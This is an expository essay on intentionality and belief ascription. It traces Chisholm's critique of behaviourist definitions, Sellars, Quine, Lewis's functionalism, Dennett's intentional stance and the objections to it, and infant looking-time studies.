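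In *Perceiving* Chisholm turned the idea into a definition. A subject expects an event $E$ if she is in a bodily state $b$ that meets at least one of these conditions:

- $b$ would be fulfilled if and only if $E$ were to occur;
- $b$ would be disrupted if and only if $E$ were not to occur.

The second condition is useful for routine expectations. A passenger who expects her bus to stop feels little when it does, but is startled if it drives on.

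Chisholm allowed that the definition might work for the dog, and left the question to psychologists. He then applied it to a man called Jones, who has heard that his aunt is waiting at the railway station. According to the definition, Jones will have a yes-feeling if she is there, or will be surprised if she isn't. The table shows how the definition can fail and what we would have to add to it each time.

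| What happens | Why the definition fails | What we must add |
|---|---|---|
| Jones stays away from the station. | He has no yes-feeling and no surprise. | "if he visits the station" |
| He goes there briefly without caring about his aunt. | He doesn't notice whether she is there. | "if he *looks for* her" |
| He meets her but takes her for a stranger. | Her presence doesn't fulfil his state. | "if he *perceives* that she is there" |
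| He goes to the railway station thinking it is the bus terminal. | Meeting her there surprises him. | "if he *believes* he is at the railway station" |
| Something he wants more distracts him. | He gives up before he finds out. | "if he has no stronger *desire*" |

The first addition is harmless because visiting a station is a physical event, but the others all use intentional words. Chisholm tried reading "perceives" as a word about light reaching the eye, but Jones's aunt may reflect light into his eyes while he takes her for someone else. She might be wearing a wig or have aged since he last saw her, or he might have lost his glasses. A list of such physical circumstances has no obvious end, and we know what belongs on it only because we know when Jones would fail to recognise his aunt.

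R. B. Braithwaite, a British philosopher of science, tried in 1946 to define belief by action. Roughly, a man believes something when he would act in a way that tends to satisfy his "springs of action" if the belief is true but not if it is false. Chisholm gives the counterexample of people who have gone over Niagara Falls. They correctly believed that the water at the bottom was deep, and they wanted to survive, but going over the falls was not a good way to survive. Even without such cases, Braithwaite would need to define "springs of action", which seem to be desires.

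### What the failed definitions prove

Chisholm concluded in 1952 that the presumption lay with Brentano's thesis, but he didn't claim to have proved that belief can't be defined in terms of behaviour. Five years later he wrote that there was "some justification" for the thesis until someone carried out the behaviourist's programme. He allowed that someone might build human belief out of simple expectations like the dog's, as C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards had suggested.

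This caution was sensible. A series of failures is some evidence that the next attempt will also fail, but philosophers fail to define all sorts of words. Nobody has defined "chair" in the language of physics, even though chairs are physical objects.

What a person does because of one belief depends on what else he believes and wants, as it did when Jay heard that Sally would be at the party. Jones, who believes that his aunt is at the station, will stay at home if he owes her money. No single belief has its own characteristic behaviour, so a definition of one belief in terms of behaviour must either give the wrong answer in some cases or mention the person's other beliefs and desires. This is a better reason than the number of failed definitions to expect intentional words to reappear in the next attempt.

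Chisholm's argument is strong against definitions of the kind that Ayer and Braithwaite proposed, but it assumes that we have to define one attitude at a time. It also leaves open what follows if belief is indefinable, and philosophers who agreed with Chisholm that such definitions fail drew very different conclusions.

### Sellars on thought and speech

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars discussed these questions with Chisholm in letters of 1956, which they published two years later. Tsuchiya points out in *Meaning and Intentionality* that neither of them thought talk of believing could be translated into purely behavioural language. But Chisholm held that we should explain the aboutness of language by the aboutness of thought, while Sellars thought that we should start with language and could explain what words mean without mentioning thoughts.

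On Sellars's view, an English speaker learns from the sentence "'Einhorn' means *unicorn*" that "Einhorn" has the same role in German as "unicorn" has in English. The role includes what German speakers infer from sentences containing the word and how those sentences affect what they do. For a word such as "Hund", it also includes responding to dogs. The sentence about "Einhorn" seems to state a relation between a word and unicorns, which is awkward because there are none, but two words can have the same role without any unicorn existing.

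Sellars then tells a story about how people could have acquired the concept of a thought, which Rosenthal (2025) sets out and defends in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*. In the story, our ancestors talk and understand one another, and they have thoughts but aren't aware of them. One day they wonder why people say the things they say, and they suppose that something inside a speaker causes her words. They can describe this cause only by the speech it produces. When a woman says that it is raining, they suppose that she is in an inner state that resembles a silent assertion that it is raining. They have now invented the concept of a thought, and they understand what a thought is about by comparing it with what a sentence is about.

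Chisholm replied that thoughts would be intentional even without language, but that nothing would be intentional if thoughts were not. The first claim is plausible for the dog that expects its food. The second is also plausible, because if the wind happened to scratch the letters "Hund" into the sand of an uninhabited planet, the marks wouldn't be about dogs.

Sellars could agree with most of this. Rosenthal explains why with Aristotle's distinction between what comes first in reality and what comes first in our knowledge. Water is made of molecules, but people understood what water was long before they knew about molecules. Likewise, thoughts cause speech and so come first in reality, but according to Sellars we understand speech first and use that to work out what thoughts are. Chisholm's reply is about whether speech depends on thought. To refute Sellars, he would also have to show that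 nobody could understand what a sentence means without already having the concept of a thought.

Chisholm might say that we get the concept of a thought from our own case, since each of us is aware of thinking about things. Rosenthal answers that being aware of a thought *as* a thought about rain already requires the concept of a thought, so the concept can't come from that awareness. This is a good point, but it doesn't rule out that awareness of our own thoughts helps us form the concept once others have started to teach it to us.

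Karl and his fox are harder for Sellars to handle, because if the job of "Hund" in German includes everything Karl does with the word, the fox will again count as a Hund. Sellars can answer that rules govern the use of words and that Karl has broken one. Other Germans would correct him. But to call a use of a word a mistake is to evaluate it, and we can't tell from a description of the noises Germans make which of them are mistakes. Gauker (2026) complains that Sellars never clearly explains the moves that his rules govern and gives no basis for evaluating them. Gauker adds that Sellars models thought on people's speech to themselves, and so doesn't explain how one person communicates with another.

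If these objections are right, Sellars may still have described correctly how we learned to talk about thoughts, but he hasn't shown that we can describe meaning in terms a behaviourist would accept.

### The primacy of the intentional

Speaks (2009) reports in *Introduction, transmission, and the foundations of meaning* that the vast majority of philosophers have since sided with Chisholm. Chisholm returned to the question in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, where he says that the German word "Pferd" refers to horses in so far as people use it to express thoughts about horses. He doesn't try to refute the opposite view. He thinks we have to choose between the two by seeing which gives the simpler set of concepts, so he sets out to define the reference of words without using any concept from the theory of language.

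His starting points include three undefined mental concepts: attributing a property to something, considering something, and endeavouring to bring something about. From these he builds the notion of conveying a thought. Suppose I put on a chef's hat and apron to make you think I am a cook. I may succeed, but I haven't conveyed anything to you. Now suppose you had asked what I do for a living, and I had answered that I wasn't allowed to say but would come tomorrow in my working clothes. If I then turn up in the hat and apron, I do convey that I am a cook, because you now realise that I *intended* you to think so.

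On Chisholm's definition, a speaker uses a name to designate a thing if she says something in order to convey a thought about that thing, and the name is the part she intends to make the hearer think of it. He agrees that causation is involved, because hearing "Pferd" has to make the hearer think of horses. But explaining how the word has this effect does not explain what it is to think of horses.

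Definitions of this kind have problems of their own, although this one seems to succeed where the behaviourists failed. In the best-known definition, Paul Grice held that to mean something by an utterance is to intend the hearer to believe it as a result of recognising that intention. Speaks gives the example of an unfaithful husband who tells his wife, "I love you, though I know you won't believe that." He means that he loves her, but he can't intend her to believe it if he is sure that she won't.

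Chisholm's definition seems to escape this example because it requires only that the speaker want the hearer to *think of* something. But Speaks objects to a similar proposal by Stephen Neale. We grasp familiar sentences almost by reflex, so a speaker who knows this can hardly expect us to think of what she means as a result of recognising her intention. Chisholm's definition includes a condition of this sort, so the objection seems to apply to him as well.

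Speaks concludes that each revision of Grice's definition creates as many problems as it solves, much the same complaint Chisholm had made about definitions of belief. If repeated failure is evidence that belief can't be reduced to behaviour, it is also evidence that the meanings of words can't be reduced to thoughts. Chisholm could claim instead that language depends on thought in a way no definition captures, but then a behaviourist could say the same about how belief depends on behaviour. The case for explaining language in terms of thought, as Chisholm does, has to rest on something else, such as the marks in the sand or the dog that expects food without having a word for it.

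### Quine's dilemma

Quine accepted in *Word and Object* (1960) that talk of belief cannot be reduced to talk of behaviour. In section 45, he says one can conclude from this either that intentional language is indispensable and needs a separate science, or that it has no sound basis and a science of it would be empty. Quine drew the second conclusion, though Brentano would have drawn the first.

Quine's reason comes from translation. He imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has studied. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might instead mean a brief stage in a rabbit's history, or a collection of attached rabbit parts. She can't settle which by pointing, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to its parts. She can ask further questions, but she has to translate those too, and she can make any of the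 three meanings fit by adjusting the rest of her translation. Quine thought that different translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that there would then be no fact about which was right.

When we report what a foreigner believes, we use a sentence of our own that we think corresponds to his. If there is no fact about which of our sentences corresponds to his, there is no fact about exactly what he believes. For Quine, this explains why nobody could define belief in behavioural terms. He thought that neither behaviour nor anything else settles what people believe.

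Quine did not want to stop people talking about beliefs in daily life. He compared attributing a belief to acting, because we imagine ourselves in someone's position and say what we would say there. We can do this even for animals that can't speak. But he thought that a description of what the world is ultimately like should mention only how organisms are built and how they behave.

The fact that a vocabulary is irreducible isn't by itself a good reason to drop it from science. Nobody can define "money" in physical terms, since coins, banknotes and entries in a computer have no interesting physical property in common, but economics doesn't seem empty for that reason. Quine could answer that the physical facts, including facts about what people do, at least settle what counts as money, whereas he thinks they don't settle what "Gavagai" means. This is a better argument, but it depends on his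 claim about translation, which is much more controversial than Chisholm's claim about definitions. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely settles a theory in physics either, and that Quine had given no reason to treat linguistics differently.

It would also be strange for talk of beliefs and desires to work so well if, as Quine holds, it had no sound basis. If you know that Jones wants to see his aunt and thinks she is at the station, you can predict where he will be in half an hour, and you will usually be right. A physicist who knew only the positions of the particles in Jones's body would find this extremely difficult.

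### Defining belief and desire together

Functionalists agree with Chisholm about the circle but deny that it does any harm. They hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. In the early 1970s, the American philosopher David Lewis showed how to turn this idea into a method of definition.

A simple piece of algebra shows why a circle can be harmless. Suppose that $x$ is the number that gives 10 when we add it to $y$, and that $y$ is the number that gives 4 when we subtract it from $x$. We have explained each number by mentioning the other. But the two equations together have only one solution, so we have succeeded in saying that $x$ is 7 and $y$ is 3:

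$$x + y = 10,\qquad x - y = 4$$

Lewis's own example is a detective who gathers the household and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to commit the murder. The detective then says what each of them did, partly by describing what they did with one another. If exactly three people fit the story, the listeners have learned from it what it takes to be X, Y or Z, even if they don't yet know who those three are.

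We can apply the method to a small theory about a dog, which uses one belief-like state and one desire. The bell makes the dog expect food, and a day without food makes it want food. If it both expects and wants food, it goes to its bowl, but if it is in only one state, it stays where it is. Neither state has a characteristic behaviour of its own, because a dog that expects food but has just eaten stays where it is, and so does a hungry dog that has heard no bell.

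Now replace "expecting food" with the variable $x$ and "wanting food" with the variable $y$. Let $T(x,y)$ abbreviate the result:

- the bell causes $x$;
- a day without food causes $y$;
- $x$ and $y$ together cause the dog to go to its bowl, but neither does so alone.

The theory now amounts to the claim that there are two states related in this way:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\;T(x,y)$$

If exactly one pair of states fits, we can define both terms at once:

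$$\text{The dog expects food} \iff \exists x\,\exists y\,[\,T(x,y)\ \land\ \text{the dog is in } x\,]$$

$$\text{The dog wants food} \iff \exists x\,\exists y\,[\,T(x,y)\ \land\ \text{the dog is in } y\,]$$

The right-hand sides mention the bell, the food, the bowl and causes, but contain no intentional words. A physiologist could then look inside the dog for the two states. If she found that they were two patterns of brain activity, Lewis would say she had discovered what the dog's expectation and desire are.

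Functionalism has a good answer to the argument about Jones. Chisholm couldn't say what Jones expects without mentioning what Jones perceives, wants and believes about the station. A functionalist would put all of this into the theory and then replace every mental word with a variable. She can also allow for mistakes. Karl's belief that there is a dog in front of him is a state that dogs usually cause, but a fox can sometimes cause it too. His idea of a unicorn can get its place in the theory from its connections with his beliefs about horses and horns, so no unicorn has to cause it.

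But the method shows only what form a definition would take. A theory of Jones would need far more than the three sentences in the theory of the dog, and nobody has written it out. Lewis suggested using the platitudes about the mind that everybody knows, such as that people usually try to get what they want. In 1957 Chisholm accepted that someone might carry out such a programme one day, so until someone states the theory, Chisholm can still say that the presumption is on his side.

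Three sentences are too few. Someone could build a toy with one switch that closes when the bell rings and another that closes after a day without food, as measured by a clock. When both are closed, the toy rolls to the bowl. The two switches fit our theory, but few people would say that the toy expects anything. A functionalist will answer that a real dog's expectation has many other effects. For example, if the bell rings for a week and no food comes, the dog stops going to the bowl. This is a fair reply, but someone could add a part that makes the toy stop too, and functionalists don't agree on how much would be enough.

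Content raises a deeper difficulty. The dog has one expectation and one desire, so the theory needs only two variables for it. A person can believe any of an unlimited number of things, including many that nobody has believed before, so we can't give each belief its own variable and its own list of causes and effects. The theory needs general statements that cover every $p$ at once, such as this one: if someone wants it to be the case that $p$, and believes that doing $A$ will bring it about that $p$, then she tends to do $A$. But to apply this to Jones, we have to know which of his brain states is the belief *that his aunt is at the station*, and so what it is for a brain state to have that content. Chisholm would say that this is the question he had been asking. A functionalist can answer that a state has whatever content makes the general statements true of Jones, or can turn to causal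 and biological theories, which explain a state's content by its causes or its history.

The general statements are very important to the first of these answers. They describe someone who acts sensibly given what she believes and wants, which people do only some of the time. To decide what Jones believes, we look for the beliefs and desires that would make his behaviour reasonable. We do something similar when we predict that he will be at the station, and we don't need to know anything about his brain.

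Dennett had studied with Quine at Harvard before he went to Oxford, and he accepted that we can't translate sentences about belief one by one into sentences about behaviour. He also agreed with Quine that science shouldn't have to accept a kind of aboutness that nothing physical could explain. But he didn't want to give up a vocabulary that lets us predict people's behaviour so well. A definition like Lewis's had to wait for the full theory, and nobody could say when that would arrive. In 1971 Dennett stopped looking for a definition and asked instead under what conditions it is *justified* to attribute beliefs to something.

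## How Dennett's intentional stance predicts behaviour

Dennett discussed how to test for intentional language in his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), but gave the matter only a footnote in *Intentional Systems* (1971). There he counted an idiom as intentional if it broke the substitution rule or the existence rule. He admitted that this looked slapdash, but philosophers usually agree about particular cases even when they can't agree on a test, and he wanted to move on to what we gain by using words such as "believes".

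Dennett argued that ascribing beliefs and desires to things lets us predict their behaviour. He called something an intentional system if we can at least sometimes explain and predict its behaviour this way, whatever it is made of and whether or not it is conscious. Because this definition refers to someone making predictions, Dennett introduced it with an example of a person who has a practical reason to make them. She is playing chess against a computer and wants to know its next move.

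### Three ways to predict a chess computer

| Stance | What the predictor needs | What she can predict | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of the machine's parts and the laws of physics | Anything the machine does, including breaking down | There are too many parts to keep track of |
| Design | The program, and the assumption that the machine runs it properly | The move the program prescribes | A part breaks, or the program is too complicated to follow |
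| Intentional | The machine's goals, the rules, its information about the game, and the assumption that it chooses well | The best move, or a short list of good ones | The program plays badly, or the predictor can't tell which moves are good |

Chess computers in 1971 printed their moves, so from the physical stance one could in principle predict a move by tracing the electrical energy through the circuits until the type struck the paper, though Dennett calls this a pointless labour. In practice people take the physical stance when something simple has gone wrong, as in the predictions "It isn't plugged in" and "it won't work with all that flood water in it". The design and intentional stances can't supply such predictions, because both assume that the machine is working.

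The design stance predicts behaviour from what the parts are for. Someone who has a chess computer's program can work out its next move by following the instructions by hand. The parts can be described at several levels. A programmer might divide the computer into a part that proposes moves and a part that checks their consequences, while an engineer might divide it into transistors and switches. We take the same stance when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to use physics to predict what it will do.

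According to Dennett, the best chess programs had already become too complex for their designers to predict by following the program. An opponent does better to predict that the machine will make the most rational move. She then assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. Her prediction also depends on what information she thinks the machine has, which may include facts about her as well as the board, such as that she can't see four moves ahead.

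A weak player can't find the best move, so she can't predict it either. This problem has grown since 1971, because chess programs now beat every human player. But she can still use the stance to predict that the program will win, and that it won't leave its queen where she can take it for nothing.

One person can use all three stances on the same chess computer. She might take the intentional stance to play against it, the design stance to improve its program, and the physical stance to repair it. She can also refuse the intentional stance and, as Dennett puts it, "accept its checkmates". If the word "belief" bothers her, she can call what she ascribes to the computer "information" or "Intentional whatnots", and her predictions will be the same.

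### From circumstances to action

Dennett (1981) sets out the strategy as a procedure in *True Believers*. We can apply it to an example from his earlier paper, in which a mouse sees a cat waiting at the left-hand mousehole and a piece of cheese at the right-hand one.

The predictor first decides to treat the mouse as rational. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. This would give the mouse infinitely many beliefs, but the predictor cares only about those that affect what it does next. If the mouse turns out to be less rational than this, she lowers her estimate of its rationality.

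She then works out what the mouse believes. The basic rule is to attribute the beliefs it ought to have. From this Dennett derives a more useful rule, to attribute all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience so far has made available. The mouse has seen the cat and the cheese, so it believes the cat is on the left and the cheese is on the right. It has no belief about a second cat asleep upstairs, because it has had no experience of that cat.

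The rule attributes only relevant beliefs, so it leaves out much that is in plain view. Dennett says that he doesn't normally know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in the room he is sitting in, although he could easily find out. Even with this limit, the rule attributes slightly too many beliefs, because people forget important things. We still hold one another to it quite strictly. Hardly anyone will believe a man who says "I didn't know the gun was loaded" if he was awake and watching when someone loaded it.

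Dennett's rule for desires is similar, which is to attribute those the system ought to have. For people, he lists survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain, and adds whatever they believe to be the best means to these ends. The mouse wants to eat and stay alive, so it wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat.

Speech makes far more specific desires possible. Nobody could tell just by watching a man that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. But speech can also make a desire look more exact than it was, because we often can't ask for something without saying more than we meant. In Dennett's example, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many, so the customer has to give a number even if he had none in mind.

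The rule for attributing beliefs yields only true ones, so a false belief requires a special explanation of how it arose. In Dennett's example, a man believes that there is a snake on the barstool. There isn't, but he correctly believes that he seems to see one, and that he is sitting in a bar less than a yard from the stool. If someone has put a stuffed cat by the left-hand hole, the mouse falsely believes that a cat is there, and we can explain why by describing what it saw.

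Dennett concludes that most of what anyone believes is true. The ancient Greek philosopher Democritus may have been wrong about everything in physics, but he also had countless true everyday beliefs, such as which house he lived in and what to look for in a good pair of sandals. Dennett admits that nobody knows how to count beliefs, so "most" is imprecise.

Finally, the predictor asks what an agent with these beliefs and desires ought to do. The mouse ought to go right, so she predicts that it will.

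This procedure lets us start attributing beliefs and desires despite the circle that defeated the behaviourists' definitions. Dennett accepts that we can't escape the circle in any single case by collecting more behaviour. He thinks we can start anyway because people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. Chisholm would rightly point out that "the beliefs they ought to have" is an intentional phrase, so belief remains undefined. But we don't need a definition of belief to predict behaviour.

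Anyone who predicts behaviour from the intentional stance has to assume rationality, and so can't explain it. Dennett would bet that more than nine hundred out of a thousand American mathematicians would say thirty-five if asked what seven times five is. He would very probably win, but he would learn nothing about how mathematicians multiply. He compares such predictions to a loan of intelligence, which psychologists have to repay by describing mechanisms that are not themselves intelligent.

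### How much a chess player gains

In a typical chess position a player has very many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen have anything to be said for them. Some illustrative numbers show what this is worth. Suppose that there are 35 legal moves and that six of them are sensible. We can measure the predictor's uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If $N$ moves are equally likely, her uncertainty is $\log_2 N$ bits:

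$$\log_2 35 \approx 5.1,\qquad \log_2 6 \approx 2.6$$

If a chess player assumes that her opponent plays sensibly, her chance of guessing the next move rises from one in 35 to one in six. The advantage grows quickly as she looks further ahead. There are about 1.5 million possible sequences of four moves if 35 moves are available each time, but only 1,296 if she can narrow each choice to six.

Real opponents sometimes blunder. Suppose that hers plays one of the six sensible moves nine times out of ten, and otherwise plays one of the remaining 29 at random. If she knows this, her uncertainty is:

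$$0.9\log_2\frac{6}{0.9}+0.1\log_2\frac{29}{0.1}\approx 3.3$$

This is worse than 2.6 bits but still much better than 5.1. So the assumption of rationality can be useful without being strictly true.

Outside chess, we have no list of legal moves, and the strategy works best for fairly coarse predictions. We can't foresee the exact words of a politician's speech, but we may be confident that he will side with the unions against his party. The strategy also works for unprecedented events. Dennett imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. We can predict that the President would meet the Cabinet and dismiss him, that journalists would report this, and that readers would write letters to the editor about it. Nobody could predict these events from any practical extension of physics or biology.

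### The lectern that wants to stay put

Dennett raises the obvious objection that his definition would make everything an intentional system. Suppose the lectern in a lecture hall believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett answers that the intentional strategy tells us nothing about the lectern that we didn't already know. We were already certain that it would stay where it was, and we chose its belief and desire to fit. If a porter had moved it to the window, we could have said that it wanted to be there. The mouse is different, because we worked out its beliefs and desires from its situation before we knew which way it would go.

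Many cases lie between the lectern and the mouse. Dennett advises gardeners in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second best. Describing apple trees, lightning or even a thermostat in this way is somewhat useful, though a botanist or a physicist could manage without it. How much the intentional stance helps therefore depends on what else the predictor knows, which raises the question of whether having beliefs depends on the observer.

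*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter requirement, the "unity condition", which allows us to use intentional concepts only if they unite episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The lectern fails this condition because it only does one thing.

Dennett illustrates the intentional stance with a mouse that has been trained to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. The experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of movements, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. But if we think that it wants food and believes that pressing the bar brings food, we will expect it to take a fifth step. We would also expect it to walk around an obstacle, even though this takes quite different movements from walking straight.

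A behaviourist can reply that the mouse learned to produce an effect, the lowering of the bar, by whatever movements it took. Dennett answers with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two lines make us misjudge their lengths. Suppose we have rewarded a man for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures, and we now show him the illusion. If the effect he has learned to produce is the pressing of the button under the longer picture, the arrowheads shouldn't fool him. But we expect him to press the button under the line that *looks* longer, because he acts on what he believes.

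The example works well against the behaviourist but is awkward for Dennett. To predict the man's choice, we need to know that arrowheads fool people, and we can't infer this from an ideal of rationality.

### Predicting mistakes

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, argues that we ordinarily predict behaviour using what we know about how people fall short of ideal rationality. In one example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. In another, an astronaut sends her craft into a spin because she forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid she could see through the window. We understand her mistake at once, although an ideally rational agent would never make it.

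Psychologists have also found errors that most people make. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see one side of four cards and say which ones they must turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number. In one group of 128 university students who tried a version of the puzzle, only five got it right. The same two wrong answers keep recurring. Someone who predicted that each student would choose rationally would have been wrong about 123 of them.

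Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings and calls them the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, we do our best to avoid attributing irrationality. If a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person didn't hear or wanted something else. If he keeps surprising us, we give up on the intentional stance and predict his behaviour as we would a faulty machine's. Stich says the hard line is false of the boy with the lemonade. It is much more plausible for someone whose mistakes we can't imagine making ourselves.

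Dennett supports the hard line with an analogy. Suppose that weak chess players make three illegal moves in an average game without noticing. We wouldn't say that they are playing a different game, with an "Official Tolerance Rule" that permits three illegal moves. Likewise, he thinks, a theory of belief shouldn't make room for a fixed amount of error. The analogy is a good defence of the idea that a mistake remains a mistake however common it is, but it is less useful for prediction. Anyone predicting these players' games should take account of the illegal moves as well as the rules.

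The soft line allows for this. In a later paper that Stich quotes, Dennett grants that we learn many generalisations about how people fall short, but insists that we add them to a framework of what people ought to believe and do. Stich prefers this to the hard line but doubts that any such framework exists. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there. He thinks that we barely understand these questions, let alone have a theory for answering them.

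Dennett replied in "Making Sense of Ourselves", which he later included in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To judge what is rational, he relies on our shared sense of what it is reasonable to think and do, which no formal theory captures. He doesn't require people to be perfectly consistent or to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. This makes the assumption of rationality easier to accept but harder to test, because it is no longer clear what would count against it.

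Dennett's reply about the lemonade is more persuasive. He supposes that a glass costs 12 cents, that the customer pays with a quarter, and that the boy hands back a dime and a penny. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised, to blush and to produce two more cents. We expect him to be surprised because he believed he had given the right change, and to blush because he didn't want to get it wrong. So we treat him as a sensible person both before and after his mistake.

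It is much harder to say what the boy believed while he was making the mistake. He might have thought that 12 from 25 leaves 11, or that a dime and a penny make 13 cents, or nothing so definite. Dennett suggests that to explain the mistake itself, we would have to take the design stance and find out how the boy does arithmetic.

This seems right, but accepting it means conceding a good deal to Stich. A teacher who knows which sums seven-year-olds get wrong can predict the boy's mistake. If that knowledge belongs to the design stance, we combine the two stances in our everyday predictions about people, and the intentional stance alone doesn't explain why those predictions succeed.

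Dennett also argued that we should expect creatures to be rational, because natural selection would not produce a capacity for belief unless most of the resulting beliefs were true. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which needn't be true. Suppose an animal falls ill after one meal and from then on takes every similar food to be poisonous. It will have many false beliefs, but if there is plenty else to eat, it may live longer than an animal that checks. The example shows that we can't work out from the theory of evolution which beliefs a creature has unless we also know a lot about how it lives, though it doesn't show that most beliefs are false.

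### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Stich thinks we measure other people against ourselves rather than against an ideal. He takes the idea from Quine, who said that we attribute a belief by imagining ourselves in the other person's state of mind. This explains why familiar mistakes don't puzzle us. We forget things and get sums wrong too, so we can easily imagine being the astronaut or the boy.

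Oscar, a safety engineer at a factory, fails to prevent an explosion. His data implied that there was danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Otto, who works there too, has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He sees it flash and does nothing, and says afterwards that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. Each man failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what he believed, but we excuse Oscar and suspect Otto of lying. An ideal reasoner would have drawn both conclusions, so comparing the men with an ideal reasoner doesn't explain why we treat them differently. We do so because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

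In "Making Sense of Ourselves", Dennett objects that imagining having another person's beliefs may only be a form of theorising. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks himself what he will do when the wind blows, his answer will depend on how much he knows about bridges. He asks why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different.

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman answered in 1989 that a mind can imitate another mind without a theory, because the two work in similar ways. We all have a capacity for making decisions, so we can feed it pretended beliefs and desires and see what it decides. We have nothing similar that would let us imitate a suspension bridge. This is a good answer for people but less convincing for the mouse. A woman who dislikes cheese won't predict that the mouse will ignore it, so she must be correcting for differences between herself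 and mice, which requires knowing something about mice.

Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, attack a different claim, that a report of someone's belief *means* he is in a state that would normally make the speaker say the same thing. They describe a three-year-old who hears his father discuss the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. The child gathers that his father has beliefs about something he himself can't understand or express. That thought is surely true, but on this analysis it contradicts itself, because no state would normally make the child say those things. This is a strong objection to an account of what belief reports mean, but it doesn't affect someone who only says that we often *predict* people by imagining ourselves in their place.

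### Predicting people without assuming that they are rational

Fodor and Lepore also reject the claim that we have to assume rationality. Dennett had argued that attributing beliefs to something doesn't help us predict what it will do unless we also assume that it believes what follows from them, since otherwise we can't rule out that it will do something utterly stupid. Fodor and Lepore reply that our predictions would still be worth having if people drew a simple inference only 87 per cent of the time. They are right, because a chess player can still usefully predict the moves of an opponent who blunders one time in ten.

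Fodor and Lepore then give examples of predictions in which rationality seems to play no part. The Moon looks larger near the horizon, and we can confidently predict that it will look larger to a stranger, although psychologists don't agree about the cause. A chess player who always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, will probably fall for the next one. A customer can predict that a newsboy who has reliably brought the paper will bring it tomorrow, even if the customer has never wondered about his motives. Sailors on the American Atlantic coast predict the summer winds in the same way, without knowing what causes them. Fodor and Lepore say we need only a reliable connection between one state and the next.

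The examples show that we can predict what people will think and do without assuming that they are rational, but they all involve something that has happened many times before. Suppose that a flood closes the newsboy's usual road. We know from his record that he normally delivers the paper, but not which way he will go now. If we also know that he wants his wages and has heard about the other bridge, we can guess that he will use it. The Secretary of State's confession is a more extreme case, since nobody has watched a series of such confessions.

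Fodor and Lepore could say that we rely here on a very general law, that people usually do what they intend. But we would still have to find out what the President intends, and the natural way is to ask what it would make sense for him to do. Fodor and Lepore accept that the mental processes behind behaviour are typically rational, and deny only that we must assume this to attribute beliefs.

Dennett sometimes makes a stronger claim, that a system of mostly false beliefs is impossible because it wouldn't deserve to be called a system of beliefs. Fodor and Lepore invent the word "shmeliefs" to answer him. Shmeliefs are exactly like beliefs except that they could be mostly false. If Dennett is only telling us what the word "belief" means, then perhaps people have shmeliefs instead and are no worse off for it. He would have to show that nothing could be about the world unless it was mostly right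 about the world, and he can't show that by appealing to the meaning of a word.

So assuming rationality seems to be a useful default in a new situation where we have no relevant record. This is a weaker claim than Dennett made in 1971, when he held that to assume something is an intentional system *is* to assume that it is rational.

### What infants expect

If people start from a default of this kind, it might show in infants, who have had little time to learn how others behave. In "Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age" (1995), György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation in which a ball jumped over a barrier to reach another ball, and repeated it until the infants lost interest. They then removed the barrier, and the ball either made the same jump, which was now unnecessary, or went straight to the other ball.

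Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. These infants had already seen the ball jump many times, so if they had noticed only its movements, the straight path should have surprised them more. Instead, they looked longer at the jump. A second group, which had seen the ball jump from the start even though the barrier wasn't in its way, showed no such preference. A later review, *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, says that infants interpret the ball's movement in this way by nine months at the latest.

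Later experimenters found a similar expectation in twenty infants of about six months. Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021) describe that study, which they repeated online, in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*. In the original laboratory study, the infants watched a figure leap just high enough to clear a tall barrier. They saw this six to 14 times, usually until their attention had dropped by half. The experimenters then replaced the barrier with a lower one. The figure sometimes leapt as high as before and sometimes just high enough to clear the new barrier, and the infants looked longer at the needlessly high leap.

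For the online version, 27 infants aged between six and 13 months watched the videos at home. Two people who couldn't see which video was playing timed how long each infant looked. Chuey and colleagues compared the online and laboratory versions of this study and three others, and concluded that the two methods give comparable results. The samples are small, but it is encouraging that the effect doesn't seem to depend on the laboratory.

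Infants also seem to infer desires from actions. According to *Dangerous Ground*, infants of 12 to 15 months expect others to avoid danger, and they infer that someone values a goal more if that person has accepted greater danger to reach it.

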